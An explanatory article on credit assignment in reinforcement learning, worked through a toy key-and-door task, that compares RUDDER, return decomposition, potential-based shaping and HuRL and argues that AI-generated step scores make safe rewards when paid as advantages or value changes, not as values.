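# Dense learned rewards and credit assignment: do AI-generated step rewards track good value functions?

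## Delayed rewards, value functions and learned per-step rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and in many tasks it is almost always zero. For example, a chess program may receive +1 only when it wins, and a language model working on a maths problem only when its final answer is right. The agent then has to work out which of its steps caused the outcome. This is the credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky described in 1961, and it gets harder as tasks get longer.

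One remedy for delayed rewards is to have an AI model score every step, so that the agent learns from frequent rewards instead of a single late one. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) report that such scores correlate with the value function of a well-trained agent, which is roughly the reward that agent can still expect from its current state. They think this can make credit assignment much easier. If an AI model's step scores resemble a good value function, are they good rewards?

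Sutton and Barto (2018) argue in the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, that a reward should express what the designer wants, not how to get it. Their example is a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and may find a way to capture them while losing the game. Raising the reward without achieving what the designer meant it to measure is now usually called reward hacking. In their view, advice about method belongs in the agent's starting policy or starting value function. An AI model's estimate that the agent is getting closer to the goal is this kind of advice, so their argument is a reason to doubt the proposal of using it as a reward.

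### A key, a door and a goal

One of the test environments that Klissarov and colleagues use is a small grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. Without the grid, the task has four stages: Start, Key held, Door open and Goal. The current stage is the state, the situation in which the agent has to choose between two actions. "Advance" moves it to the next stage, and "wait" leaves it where it is. Reaching the Goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other move gives 0. This reward is sparse, whereas a dense reward would assign a number to every step, or nearly every step.

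A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one episode. Its return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ is the discount, 0.9 in this example. An agent that advances three times in a row collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. If it waits once, the 1 arrives a step later and the return drops to about 0.73. Without a discount, waiting would not lower the return. Sutton and Barto illustrate this problem with an exercise in which a maze robot earns +1 for escaping, with no discount, and never gets better at escaping.

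A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The value function V gives the return the agent can expect from each state if it follows a given policy, and V* is the value function under the best policy. In the example, the best policy is to advance every time. Door open is then worth 1.00, because the next move earns the reward. Key held is one step further back and worth 0.90, and Start is worth 0.81.

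The Goal has a value of 0 because value includes only the reward still to come, and the episode ends at the Goal.

A stage's value is also defined only for a particular policy. An agent that flips a coin between advancing and waiting can expect about 0.61 from Start, 0.74 from Key held and 0.91 from Door open. For an agent that always waits, the value of every stage is zero.

The action value Q is the expected return from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards. The advantage A is Q minus V, which measures how much better the action is than what the policy does on average. Under the best policy, the values are as follows.

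| Stage | V* | Q* of advance | Q* of wait | Advantage of wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 | −0.08 |
| Key held | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.09 |
| Door open | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

Under the best policy, advancing has an advantage of zero in every state, because that policy always advances. For the coin-flipping agent, advancing from Door open has an advantage of about +0.09.

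*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) treats action values as a proxy for an action's influence on an outcome, and says that the mathematical nature of credit remains poorly understood. Much of the field is less careful and simply equates an action's credit with its advantage.

### Why a late reward slows learning

The agent has to estimate the values in the table above from experience, and both basic ways of doing so work less well when the reward comes late.

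Temporal-difference learning updates an estimate after every step, using the estimate for the next state as a stand-in for the rest of the episode:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

In this rule, r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and α is the step size, which sets how far each new experience shifts the old estimate. Suppose all estimates begin at zero, α is 0.1 and the agent advances every time. In the first episode, the estimates for Start and Key held stay at zero, because the reward for leaving each stage is zero and so is the estimate for the next one. Only the estimate for Door open changes, to 0.1. In the second episode, the estimate for Key held rises to 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.009. The estimate for Start first changes in the third episode, to about 0.0008, a thousandth of its true value. Credit moves back one stage per success and shrinks at each stage. A task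 with a hundred stages would need a hundred successes before the estimate for the first stage changed, and an agent that has not yet reached the goal learns nothing from this rule.

Monte Carlo methods wait for the episode to end and use the return that actually followed each state instead of the stand-in, so one success updates the estimate for every stage at once. A Monte Carlo estimate of a state's value is the average return of several continuations from it. This average converges on the true value as the number of visits grows, as Sutton and Barto note, but a single return can be far off. For the coin-flipping agent, the true value of Start is 0.61, but the return is 0.81 when the agent advances three times in a row and under 0.4 when it takes ten moves. In a task that it wins half the time, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the average over 25 episodes has a standard error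 of 0.1, which is as large as the value lost by waiting once at the door. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes.

As a compromise, n-step methods use a few real rewards and then an estimate of the rest. Sutton and Barto found that intermediate values of n did best on a random walk with 19 states. These methods reduce the problem, but an agent still cannot easily tell luck from good judgement when one number covers a long run of decisions. Pignatelli and colleagues add that each action affects a smaller part of the outcome in larger environments.

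Language models have made runs very long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts an easy maths answer at around 500 tokens (the word fragments that a model produces one at a time) and hard competition problems at 10,000 to 30,000 or more. Agents that browse the web or write software take 10 to over 100 turns; in one software-engineering setup they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Training usually relies on an outcome reward, based only on the final result. GRPO, a widely used training method, gives every token in an answer the same advantage. This is crude but workable for short answers. In a long task, if a wrong tool call at turn 3 leads to failure, GRPO penalises the dozens of correct actions that followed as much as the mistake itself.

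Designers can respond to delayed rewards by rearranging them. Reward redistribution moves an episode's reward to earlier steps while keeping the total the same. Potential-based shaping adds the discounted change in a score assigned to each state, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Both methods need some idea of which steps matter, and the AI model can supply it.

### Five ways to get a step reward from an AI model

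The simplest way to get per-step rewards from a language model is to describe the task to it, show it an observation (what the agent can perceive of the state, such as a screenshot or a line of text) and ask for a number to use as the reward.

The second way asks for comparisons. The model sees two observations and picks the one that shows more progress towards the goal, or declares a tie. A reward function trained on many such judgements is what "AI feedback reward" means here. The usual link between judgements and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

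P(o₁ preferred to o₂) = exp(r(o₁)) / [ exp(r(o₁)) + exp(r(o₂)) ]

Here r(o) is the score of observation o. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the judgements as closely as possible. A tie counts as half a judgement for each side. If the model chooses Key held over Start in 73 of 100 comparisons, the two scores end up about 1 apart. If it does so in 88, they end up about 2 apart.

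Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the preferences the formula predicts, so the zero point is arbitrary. The gap between two scores reflects how consistently the AI model prefers one observation to the other, which may have little to do with the difference in expected return. For example, the V* of Key held exceeds that of Start by 0.09. A score gap of 0.09 would mean that the AI model picked Key held only 52% of the time, and any competent judge will pick it far more often. The fitted scores can therefore put the stages in the right order but space them very differently from a value function.

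Designers can also have the language model write a program that computes a reward from features of the environment, such as the coordinates of a robot's gripper. Another option is to use the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers by which it represents an image or a text internally. The reward is then the similarity between the embedding of the current observation and that of a written description of the goal.

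Klissarov and colleagues compared these four methods on difficult web tasks, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and simulated robot control. The agents learned only from the generated reward, not the environment's own. Preference-based AI feedback was the only method that produced a workable reward in every domain. Asking the AI model for a numerical reward worked nearly as well on the web tasks, where episodes are short, but much worse on NetHack. The quality of code-based rewards depended heavily on whether suitable features were available, and embedding similarity performed worst. For the preference method, the AI model compared observations drawn at random from whole trajectories, under a prompt that stressed progress on the task. Both choices matter. Comparing only final states, for example, would have given the agent little information about the steps in between.

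The version used in work on language-model reasoning is the process reward model (PRM), which scores the intermediate steps of a chain of reasoning or the separate actions of an agent. The name doesn't specify what the score represents. A PRM may estimate whether a step is correct, or how likely the whole attempt is to succeed from that point. These estimates can differ because a correct step may make no progress toward a solution.

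### What a correlation compares

A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Linear correlation measures how close the pairs lie to a straight line, so it depends on the spacing between the numbers. Rank correlation uses only each number's place in the order, so the spacing doesn't affect it.

If an AI model scores Start, Key held and Door open as 1, 2 and 3, the scores have a rank correlation of 1 with V* and a linear correlation just below 1. If the last score were 100 instead, the rank correlation would still be 1, but the linear correlation would fall to 0.88. An agent rewarded with the second set of scores would face a very different task from one rewarded with the first.

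The choice of states to compare matters at least as much. Suppose the Goal, with a score of 4, is added to the earlier states with scores 1, 2 and 3. Any sensible judge of progress would score the Goal highest, but its value is 0. Adding this one state lowers the rank correlation from 1 to −0.2 and the linear correlation to about −0.66. (A researcher can avoid this by counting success itself as worth 1, but needs to say so.) The choice of states can also make the correlation misleadingly high. If the chain has ten stages before the Goal and the AI model swaps the scores of two neighbours, the rank correlation is still 0.99. Nearly all of that correlation comes from telling early stages from late ones, whereas an agent choosing its next action mostly needs to compare neighbours.

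A value function depends on the policy the agent follows. Sutton and Barto describe a grid in which the shortest path runs along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1 and a fall gives −100. Under the optimal policy, the squares along the edge have high value because the agent never steps off. But learning agents often make some choices at random to explore. If an agent does this one time in ten, it will sometimes fall from those squares, and the longer path further from the edge earns more on average. An AI model's scores for the edge squares therefore can't match both the optimal value function, V*, and the learner's own.

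Zhang argues that, for language models, each policy for finishing the task defines a different quantity, and that researchers should not combine these quantities into one number called credit. He treats the scores of PRMs and AI judges as only proxies until someone checks them against what happens when the task continues from the scored step. A reported correlation is such a check only if the report also gives the states used and the policy that continued from them.

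## How moving reward to earlier steps makes learning easier

An agent that knew V* exactly could look one step ahead and move to the best state within reach, without waiting for the end of the episode. An AI model's scores are at best a rough guess at V*. A learning method can replace the reward with these scores, add them to the reward, or also change how far ahead the agent looks, and how much harm errors in the scores do depends on which of these it does.

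### Paying out changes in a prediction

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, split an action's value into the expected immediate reward and the expected future reward. When the only reward comes at the end, nearly all of the value is in the future part, which is the hard part to estimate. They prove that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs to correct a wrong estimate can grow exponentially with the delay. They propose moving the reward to earlier steps until the expected future reward is zero. An action's value is then its expected immediate reward, which the agent can estimate by taking the action a few times and averaging the rewards.

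Moving reward to earlier steps must not change the task. Two decision processes are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. Return-equivalent processes therefore have the same best policies. A redistribution that keeps the total reward of every episode the same always produces a return-equivalent process.

In the key-and-door task without discounting, reaching the Goal earns 1 and a failed episode earns 0, so the expected return is the agent's chance of success. For an imperfect agent, this might be 0.2 at Start, 0.5 with the key, 0.9 at the open door and 1 at the Goal. RUDDER trains a model to predict the return as the episode unfolds and uses each change in the prediction as a reward.

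| Event | Prediction | Reward in a success | Reward in a failure after the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode starts | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Agent takes the key | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Agent opens the door | 0.9 | 0.4 | – |
| Agent reaches the Goal | 1 | 0.1 | – |
| Episode fails | 0 | – | −0.5 |
| Total | | 1 | 0 |

The totals match the original rewards. The 0.2 at the start is the same in every episode, so it doesn't favour any action.

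The expected future reward is zero at every stage because a correct prediction already averages over everything that can happen next. For example, an agent with the key succeeds half the time, and an open door is worth 0.9, so the agent opens the door in 5/9 of episodes (5/9 × 0.9 = 0.5). Its next reward is therefore +0.4 in 5/9 of episodes and −0.5 in the other 4/9, which averages to zero.

Suppose that the agent with the key can either unlock the door, which always works, or throw the key away, which ends the episode. Unlocking earns 0.4 and throwing the key away earns −0.5. The gap of 0.9 equals the difference between the two chances of success. One in ten episodes in which the agent unlocks the door still ends in failure, and under the original reward the agent would have to average over this bad luck. RUDDER assigns the failure to the step where it happens. This removes even more noise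 from earlier steps. After taking the key, the agent's original return is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while the redistributed reward for taking the key is always 0.3.

The example simplifies RUDDER slightly. The actual prediction covers the action the agent has just chosen as well as the state, so the expected reward is a difference between consecutive action values:

E[Rₜ₊₁ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, sₜ, aₜ] = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

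Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that a redistribution of this kind leaves an expected future reward of zero if and only if it satisfies this equation. The average immediate reward for an action then equals its original Q-value minus an amount that depends only on the state, so the advantages don't change.

The proof assumes that the whole reward arrives at the end and that there is no discount. With a discount of 0.9, the episode that fails after the key would have a return of 0.2 + 0.27 − 0.405, or 0.065, because its penalty comes later than its rewards. The equation also holds only for one policy. As the agent improves, its chances of success rise, so the predictions have to rise too. For an agent that never failed, the full reward of 1 would come at the start, with nothing afterwards. The reward also depends on the previous step as well as the current one. For example, the reward for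 opening the door is 0.4 only because the prediction was already 0.5. In general, no reward that depends on the current state and action alone can bring the expected future reward to zero.

Wrong predictions can slow learning, but they don't change which policy is best. Suppose the model gives an agent with the key a 0.7 chance of success instead of 0.5. Taking the key then earns 0.5 and opening the door only 0.2. A success still totals 1, but the expected reward from the steps after taking the key is now −0.2, and the agent has to learn from those steps that the earlier reward was too high. If the model's contributions don't add up to the actual return, RUDDER adds the difference to the reward at the end, so the total stays correct. Learning can still slow down a lot, and the RUDDER paper warns that redistribution may introduce spurious rewards that disturb it.

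Something still has to learn that taking the key raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.5. RUDDER trains an LSTM, a neural network with a memory, to do this from finished episodes. RUDDER argues that this is easier than ordinary reinforcement learning because it is pattern recognition on examples with known outcomes. However, an open door predicts success on its own, so a network that sees the full state can ignore the key and give its credit to a later step. RUDDER avoids this by giving the network the differences between consecutive observations, so that it has to store the key in memory when the agent takes it. An AI model that has already learned what keys are for might make the prediction without needing the episodes.

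On three artificial tasks, RUDDER's lead over temporal-difference and Monte Carlo learning appeared to grow exponentially with the reward delay. In one task, the agent has to walk up to a time bomb and defuse it, but each step towards the bomb brings a small penalty and running away earns an immediate reward. The authors designed these tasks to expose the weaknesses of the other methods, so the size of the lead is weak evidence about ordinary tasks. They also added RUDDER to PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and tested it on 52 Atari video games. The combination learned faster than PPO alone on 32 games and slower on 20, and finished with higher scores on 29 and lower scores on 23. Both splits are close to what chance would produce. The gains were much clearer on four games, including Bowling, that the authors picked for their delayed rewards.

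### What simpler decompositions give up

RUDDER belongs to a family of methods known as return decomposition, which split an episode's return into step rewards. The most direct member fits a reward function r̂ by least squares, so that the step rewards of each episode add up to its return. It minimises the average of

( R_episode − Σ r̂(sₜ, aₜ) )²

This assumes that the return is a sum of rewards that each depend on a single step. The assumption is more reasonable when the return is the distance a robot has run than when it is a pass or fail. There are also far fewer returns than steps, so many different reward functions fit the data, as Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*. In the key-and-door task, a reward of 1 for entering the Goal and 0 for everything else fits perfectly, but this is the sparse reward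 the designer wanted to get rid of. The method also takes a lot of computation on long episodes, because it has to process every step to use one return.

Uniform redistribution avoids both problems by not trying to tell the steps of an episode apart. Each step receives the average return of all the episodes that contained it, as Gangwani and colleagues proposed in 2020. A useless step in a lucky episode gets as much credit as the step that won it, and only the average over many episodes separates them. For the imperfect agent above, the averages would be 0.2 for Start, 0.5 for Key held and 0.9 for Door open. These are the success chances themselves, not the changes in them. An episode that failed after the key would collect 0.7 instead of 0, so uniform redistribution in this form also loses the guarantee that comes with keeping each episode's total. (Paying value estimates as rewards has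 dangers of its own, which the next section takes up.)

Ren and colleagues propose a compromise. Their randomized return decomposition picks K of an episode's T steps at random, adds up their rewards, multiplies by T/K and compares the result with the return. On average, this gives the least-squares error plus a penalty:

T² × (variance of the step rewards within the episode) × (1/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1))

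For an episode of 100 steps, the product of the two factors that contain K is 1 when K is 1, about 0.09 when K is 10, and 0 when K is 100. Using all the steps (K = 100) is ordinary least squares. If all episodes are equally long, using one step at a time (K = 1) gives uniform redistribution, apart from a division by the episode's length.

The penalty discourages solutions that put all the reward on one step, and Ren and colleagues found it crucial to their results on simulated robots. But it favors spreading reward evenly, which doesn't suit every task. If one step decided the outcome, the penalty would shift part of its credit to steps that did nothing.

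In *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) cut each episode in two at a random point and train a network to give the two parts rewards that add up to the return. A step's reward is the change in the network's output when that step is added to the opening part. They argue that splitting credit between two parts is easier than splitting it among hundreds of steps, and that the many possible cuts turn one episode into many training examples. Their method beat the earlier methods on simulated robots and mazes. Its guarantee is only approximate, because it depends on how closely the two parts' rewards add up to the return.

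### Potential-based shaping

A designer can also keep the original reward and add to it, but an added bonus for moving towards the goal can produce the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016) describes an example in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm gave an agent riding a simulated bicycle a bonus for moving towards the goal but no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

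Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that doesn't change the best policy. The designer gives each state a score Φ(s), its potential, and adds this to the reward for each move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent that rides away from the goal now gives back what it earned by approaching. The proof is a short calculation. In an episode that runs from s₀ to s_N, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

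Σ γⁱ [ γΦ(sᵢ₊₁) − Φ(sᵢ) ] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each intermediate state is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. The shaped return is therefore the original return plus γᴺΦ(s_N) minus Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence Φ(s₀) because the episode has already started at s₀. If the final state's potential is zero, shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

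Suppose an AI model scores Start, Key held and Door open as 1, 2 and 3, and the designer sets the Goal to 0. With a discount of 0.9, an agent that advances three times collects shaped rewards of 0.8, 0.7 and 1 − 3 = −2. Its shaped return is 0.8 + 0.63 − 1.62 = −0.19, which is the original return of 0.81 minus Start's score of 1. If it first waits once at Start, the original return is 0.729 and the shaped return is −0.271. Advancing straight away is better by 0.081 in both the original and the shaped return.

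Individual rewards can still look odd. In this example, the agent loses 2 for reaching the Goal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also cautions that single moves around a loop can carry positive shaping rewards. The theorem guarantees that the ranking of whole returns stays the same, but a designer who inspects the rewards one by one may wrongly conclude that something is broken.

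*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that letting the Goal keep the highest score is an unsafe way to repair the −2. In the paper's example, an agent can end the episode at one of two exits. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other gives 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the exit with zero reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential of both exits to zero solves the problem. If an episode stops at a time limit, the state the agent is in at that moment also counts as terminal and needs zero potential, even if it has its usual potential in other episodes.

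The rule has a price. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* considers tasks where only the goal earns a reward, and notes that all finite episodes that miss it then have the same shaped return. <br>

An agent that runs out of time at the open door gets no more total reward than one that never found the key. Shaping therefore helps methods that learn from individual steps, but not those that only compare the totals of failed episodes from the same start. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately leaves terminal potentials above zero, giving up the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy for a stronger effect on learning speed.

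Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task. The potential can be anything, so *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes potentials from a model that interprets images and text. The model's mistakes can slow the agent down, but they can't change which policy is best, even if the potentials change during training. Scores for actions need more care. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method for converting any reward into a potential over states, actions and time. Later work showed that this method can change the best policy after all.

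A safe potential may not help the agent learn. The ideal choice is V*. In the key-and-door task, this choice makes the shaped reward for each action equal to that action's advantage under the best policy, which is zero for advancing and slightly negative for waiting. The best value still obtainable is then zero in every state, so the agent can judge an action by its immediate reward.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose initial Q-values include the potential. Sutton and Barto think advice about method belongs in the initial value function, so their objection to rewarding progress applies little to potential-based shaping. The equivalence also means that shaping supplies only an initial guess. Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that the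 original reward still arrives late, so learning can remain exponentially slow. They tested this on a task where only the first two of twenty moves mattered, and RUDDER learned much faster than shaping with any of three potentials.

### Shortening the horizon

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, identify a missed opportunity in shaping. Even if the potential equals V*, a standard algorithm keeps its long horizon and goes on exploring distant consequences, because it has no way of knowing that the immediate reward is enough. Their method, HuRL, changes the discount along with the reward. It takes a guess at V*, the heuristic h(s), and a mixing coefficient λ between 0 and 1:

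new reward = r + (1 − λ)γ E[h(s′)]

new discount = λγ

E[h(s′)] is the average score of the next state. With λ at 1, the agent faces the original task. With λ at 0, it considers only the immediate reward and the score of the next state.

The horizon is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent. For a discount γ, it equals 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps when γ is 0.9. If λ is 0.5, the new discount λγ is 0.45, and the horizon shrinks to 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8 steps. The heuristic substitutes for the rewards beyond this shorter horizon.

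If h equals V*, the agent loses nothing by this. Advancing from Key held leads to the open door, which is worth 1. The agent's new reward is 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45, and its own estimate of what follows adds 0.45 × 1 = 0.45. The total is 0.90, the true value. Waiting is also still worth 0.81.

For an imperfect h, Cheng and colleagues split the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return into regret and bias. Regret is the part due to not having fully solved the shortened task, and a short horizon makes it easier to reduce with limited experience. Bias arises because the shortened task may have a different best policy from the original. If some constant can be added to h so that it lies within ε of V* in every state, then

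bias ≤ [ (1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)² ] × ε

This is the formal reason to want scores close to V*. With γ at 0.9 and λ at 0.5, the bound is about 30ε, so an error of 0.01 could reduce the return by up to 0.30, a large loss in a task whose best return is 0.81. With λ at 0.95, the bound falls to about 2ε, but the horizon grows to nearly 7 steps. HuRL raises λ towards 1 during training, so the agent relies on the heuristic early and on its own experience later.

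Being close to V* is a stronger requirement than correlating with it. Cheng and colleagues remark that only the relative ordering of states matters, but their theorem shows only that adding the same constant to every score has no effect. Stretching the scores can matter a great deal. For example, the scores 1, 2, 3 and 0 for Start, Key held, Door open and Goal have a rank correlation of 1 with V* and a linear correlation of 0.87. With λ at 0.5, an agent at the open door gets 1 for advancing. If it waits, it gets 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 = 1.35 at every step, which is worth about 2.45 in total, so it never goes through the door.

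The trouble here is that the score for the open door is too high, and Cheng and colleagues show that such errors are harder to contain than scores that are too low. Underestimates add to their bound only along the path of the best policy. Overestimates count wherever the agent's own policy goes, and high scores attract it. They can rule out the damage from overestimates if h is improvable, which means that in every state

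max over actions of ( r + γE[h(s′)] ) ≥ h(s)

In words, at least one action must lead to a reward and a next score that together are worth at least the current score. A score of 3 for the open door is too high, because the best action yields only 2.7. The value function of any policy meets the condition. The coin-flipping agent's values of 0.61, 0.74 and 0.91 are all too low, but the best policy in the shortened task is still to advance every time when they are used as the heuristic with λ at 0.5.

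Pessimism is therefore useful in a heuristic. Some methods for learning from recorded data give low values to states that the data hardly covers, and Cheng and colleagues prove that suitably pessimistic values are improvable. By the same reasoning, an AI model that gives high scores to states it can't assess reliably is more dangerous than one that gives them low scores. Search algorithms such as A* instead require a heuristic that never underestimates the available return.

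Cheng and colleagues tested HuRL on simulated robots, with 30 runs for each setting. In a sparse-reward task where an arm has to reach a target, they based the heuristic on the distance to the target. The standard algorithm SAC struggled, with or without shaping, while HuRL reached the best performance much faster. On four tasks with dense rewards, they fitted the heuristic to the returns of partly trained agents. HuRL again learned faster overall, though the gain was small on one task and it may have converged to a worse solution on another. SAC did worse with shaping than without it, which the researchers attributed partly to SAC's sensitivity to the scale of rewards. The comparison favours HuRL somewhat, because they tuned its λ schedule separately for each task.

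Two further tests help explain the gains. Shortening the horizon with a heuristic of zero brought no improvement, so the scores were contributing information. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, keeping the scores but raising λ above 0.98 reduced performance, which suggests that the agent also needed the shorter horizon to benefit from the scores.

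## Which form of a value estimate can safely serve as a reward

Suppose an AI model scores the key-and-door task perfectly. It gives Start 0.81, Key held 0.90 and Door open 1.00, exactly as V* does, and it gives the Goal 1.11, which continues the pattern (each stage scores 1/0.9 times the one before). The simplest way to turn these scores into a reward is to pay the agent the score of each observation it reaches. An agent that advances three times then has a return of

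0.90 + 0.9 × 1.00 + 0.81 × 1.11 = 2.70

If it stops at the open door and waits there forever, it collects 1.00 at every step, and its return is

0.90 + 0.9 × (1.00 + 0.9 × 1.00 + 0.81 × 1.00 + …) = 0.90 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.90

The best policy under this reward never finishes the task, even though the scores rank the stages perfectly. Waiting at Start forever gives a return of 8.10, while finishing straight away gives 2.70. Waiting once at the door before finishing raises that to 3.42. If the designer adds the environment's own reward of 1 for the Goal, finishing straight away still gives only 3.51.

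The problem is double counting. The open door is worth 1.00 because a reward of 1 lies one move ahead, and an agent that waits there collects that value again at every step without ever taking the reward. Waiting forever is worth 10, so the agent would go through only if the Goal scored above 10, or above 100 with a discount of 0.99.

Subtracting a constant from every score changes the agent's behaviour but not the correlation. If the constant is 1.11, the scores become −0.30, −0.21, −0.11 and 0. Finishing now earns −0.31 and waiting forever at the door earns −1.21, so the agent finishes. A reward function fitted to comparisons gives the designer no way to choose between these two sets of scores, because the Bradley-Terry model does not fix the zero point. Negative scores can also make the agent end the episode early, since every extra step lowers its total reward. In a chain of ten stages,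 advancing to the Goal earns −2.93. If a trap beside the first stage ends the episode and has a value of 0 before the subtraction, falling into it earns −1.11, so the agent would choose the trap over the Goal.

### Paying for the change in value

Potential-based shaping uses the same scores differently. With V* as the potential, and the Goal's potential set to 0, the rewards for advancing are

- from Start: 0 + 0.9 × 0.90 − 0.81 = 0
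- from Key held: 0 + 0.9 × 1.00 − 0.90 = 0
- from Door open: 1 + 0 − 1.00 = 0

Waiting earns −0.081, −0.09 and −0.10. These six numbers are exactly the advantages under the best policy.

The table compares the returns under different step rewards. When the reward is the plain change in V*, without the discount or the original reward, the Goal again scores 1.11.

| What each step pays | Advance three times | Wait forever at the open door |
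|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.81 | 0 |
| V* of the stage reached | 2.70 | 9.90 |
| Q* of the action taken | 2.43 | 8.91 |
| Plain change in V* | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Advantage | 0 | −0.81 |

Only the advantage reproduces the original gap of 0.81 between the two policies. The plain change in V* also favours finishing here, but by a much smaller margin.

The advantage is the reward that the ideal potential produces, yet it hardly correlates with the V* of the current stage. Over all six moves, the correlation is about −0.09. As the agent advances, V* rises from 0.81 to 1.00 while the reward stays at 0. For waiting, the correlation is −1, because a delay wastes more when the agent is closer to the Goal. A good dense reward therefore need not correlate with V*. If a learned reward correlates strongly with V*, that suggests it resembles a value, and the agent should receive the change in it at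 each step rather than the full amount.

Q-values cause fewer problems when the agent only has to choose among actions in one state, because Q and the advantage differ by V(s) for every action and so rank the actions in the same order. But a reinforcement learning algorithm adds up rewards over a whole episode. Using Q-values as rewards therefore adds V(s) to the total at every step, which favours policies that stay longer in high-value states.

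### The advantage of any policy is a valid reward

The best policy's advantage is the ideal reward, but nobody knows the best policy before training. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the advantage of any policy will do. The result also follows from the shaping theorem. Let μ be any policy and use its value function V_μ as the potential. The shaped reward is

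r + γV_μ(s′) − V_μ(s)

The average of r + γV_μ(s′) over the possible next states is Q_μ(s, a), so the average shaped reward is Q_μ(s, a) − V_μ(s), the advantage A_μ(s, a). A value function is always zero once the episode has ended, as the theorem requires. If the agent follows a policy π and collects these advantages, its expected return is

(original return of π) − (original return of μ)

The second term is the same whatever the agent does, so it doesn't change the ranking of policies. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) uses the shaping theorem in the same way for the special case where μ is the best policy and actions have predictable results.

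The coin-flipping agent is a poor guide to the key-and-door task, but its advantages are a valid reward. Advancing earns about 0.06, 0.07 and 0.09 at the three stages, and waiting loses the same amounts. Finishing directly then has a return of 0.20 and waiting forever has a return of −0.61, so the gap is still 0.81. For the agent that always waits, every stage has a value of zero, so its advantage is the original sparse reward, which is also valid but doesn't help with learning.

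In practice, the designer has only an estimate of the advantage. Jia and colleagues bound the damage for an episode of H steps. If the estimate has a typical (root-mean-square) error of ε on the training data, an agent that fully optimises it falls short of the best return by at most

2H × √C × ε

C is the largest factor by which any policy could visit some state and action more often than the data did. With 20 steps, a C of 4 and an error of 0.01, the bound is 0.8, and the total reward in this setting is at most 1. So the guarantee is weak unless the estimate is very accurate or the episodes are short. A large C weakens it further, and C is likely to be large once training changes the states the agent visits.

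For Q-values, they construct a two-move task where even exact values fail as rewards. The agent first enters a left or right room, which gives no reward. The two actions in the left room give rewards of 1 and 0, and those in the right room give 2/3 and 1/2. The best plan is to go left and get the reward of 1. Let μ be a policy that goes left but takes the worse action in whichever room it enters. Its Q-values for the first move are then 0 for left and 1/2 for right. The next table gives the totals when the agent takes the better action in each room.

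| What each step pays | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 |
| Q_μ | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 |
| A_μ | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent rewarded with Q_μ goes right and loses a third of the possible return. It receives 1/2 for entering the right room and then the full 2/3 for its action there, although the first reward already included most of the second. The advantage for that action is only the remaining 1/6. The agent goes wrong even though this task has nowhere to wait, so fixing the length of the episodes does not make Q-values safe. The Q-values of the best policy would correctly favor left here (2 for left and 4/3 for right), but a designer who estimates Q by sampling an ordinary model's completions of the task gets Q_μ.

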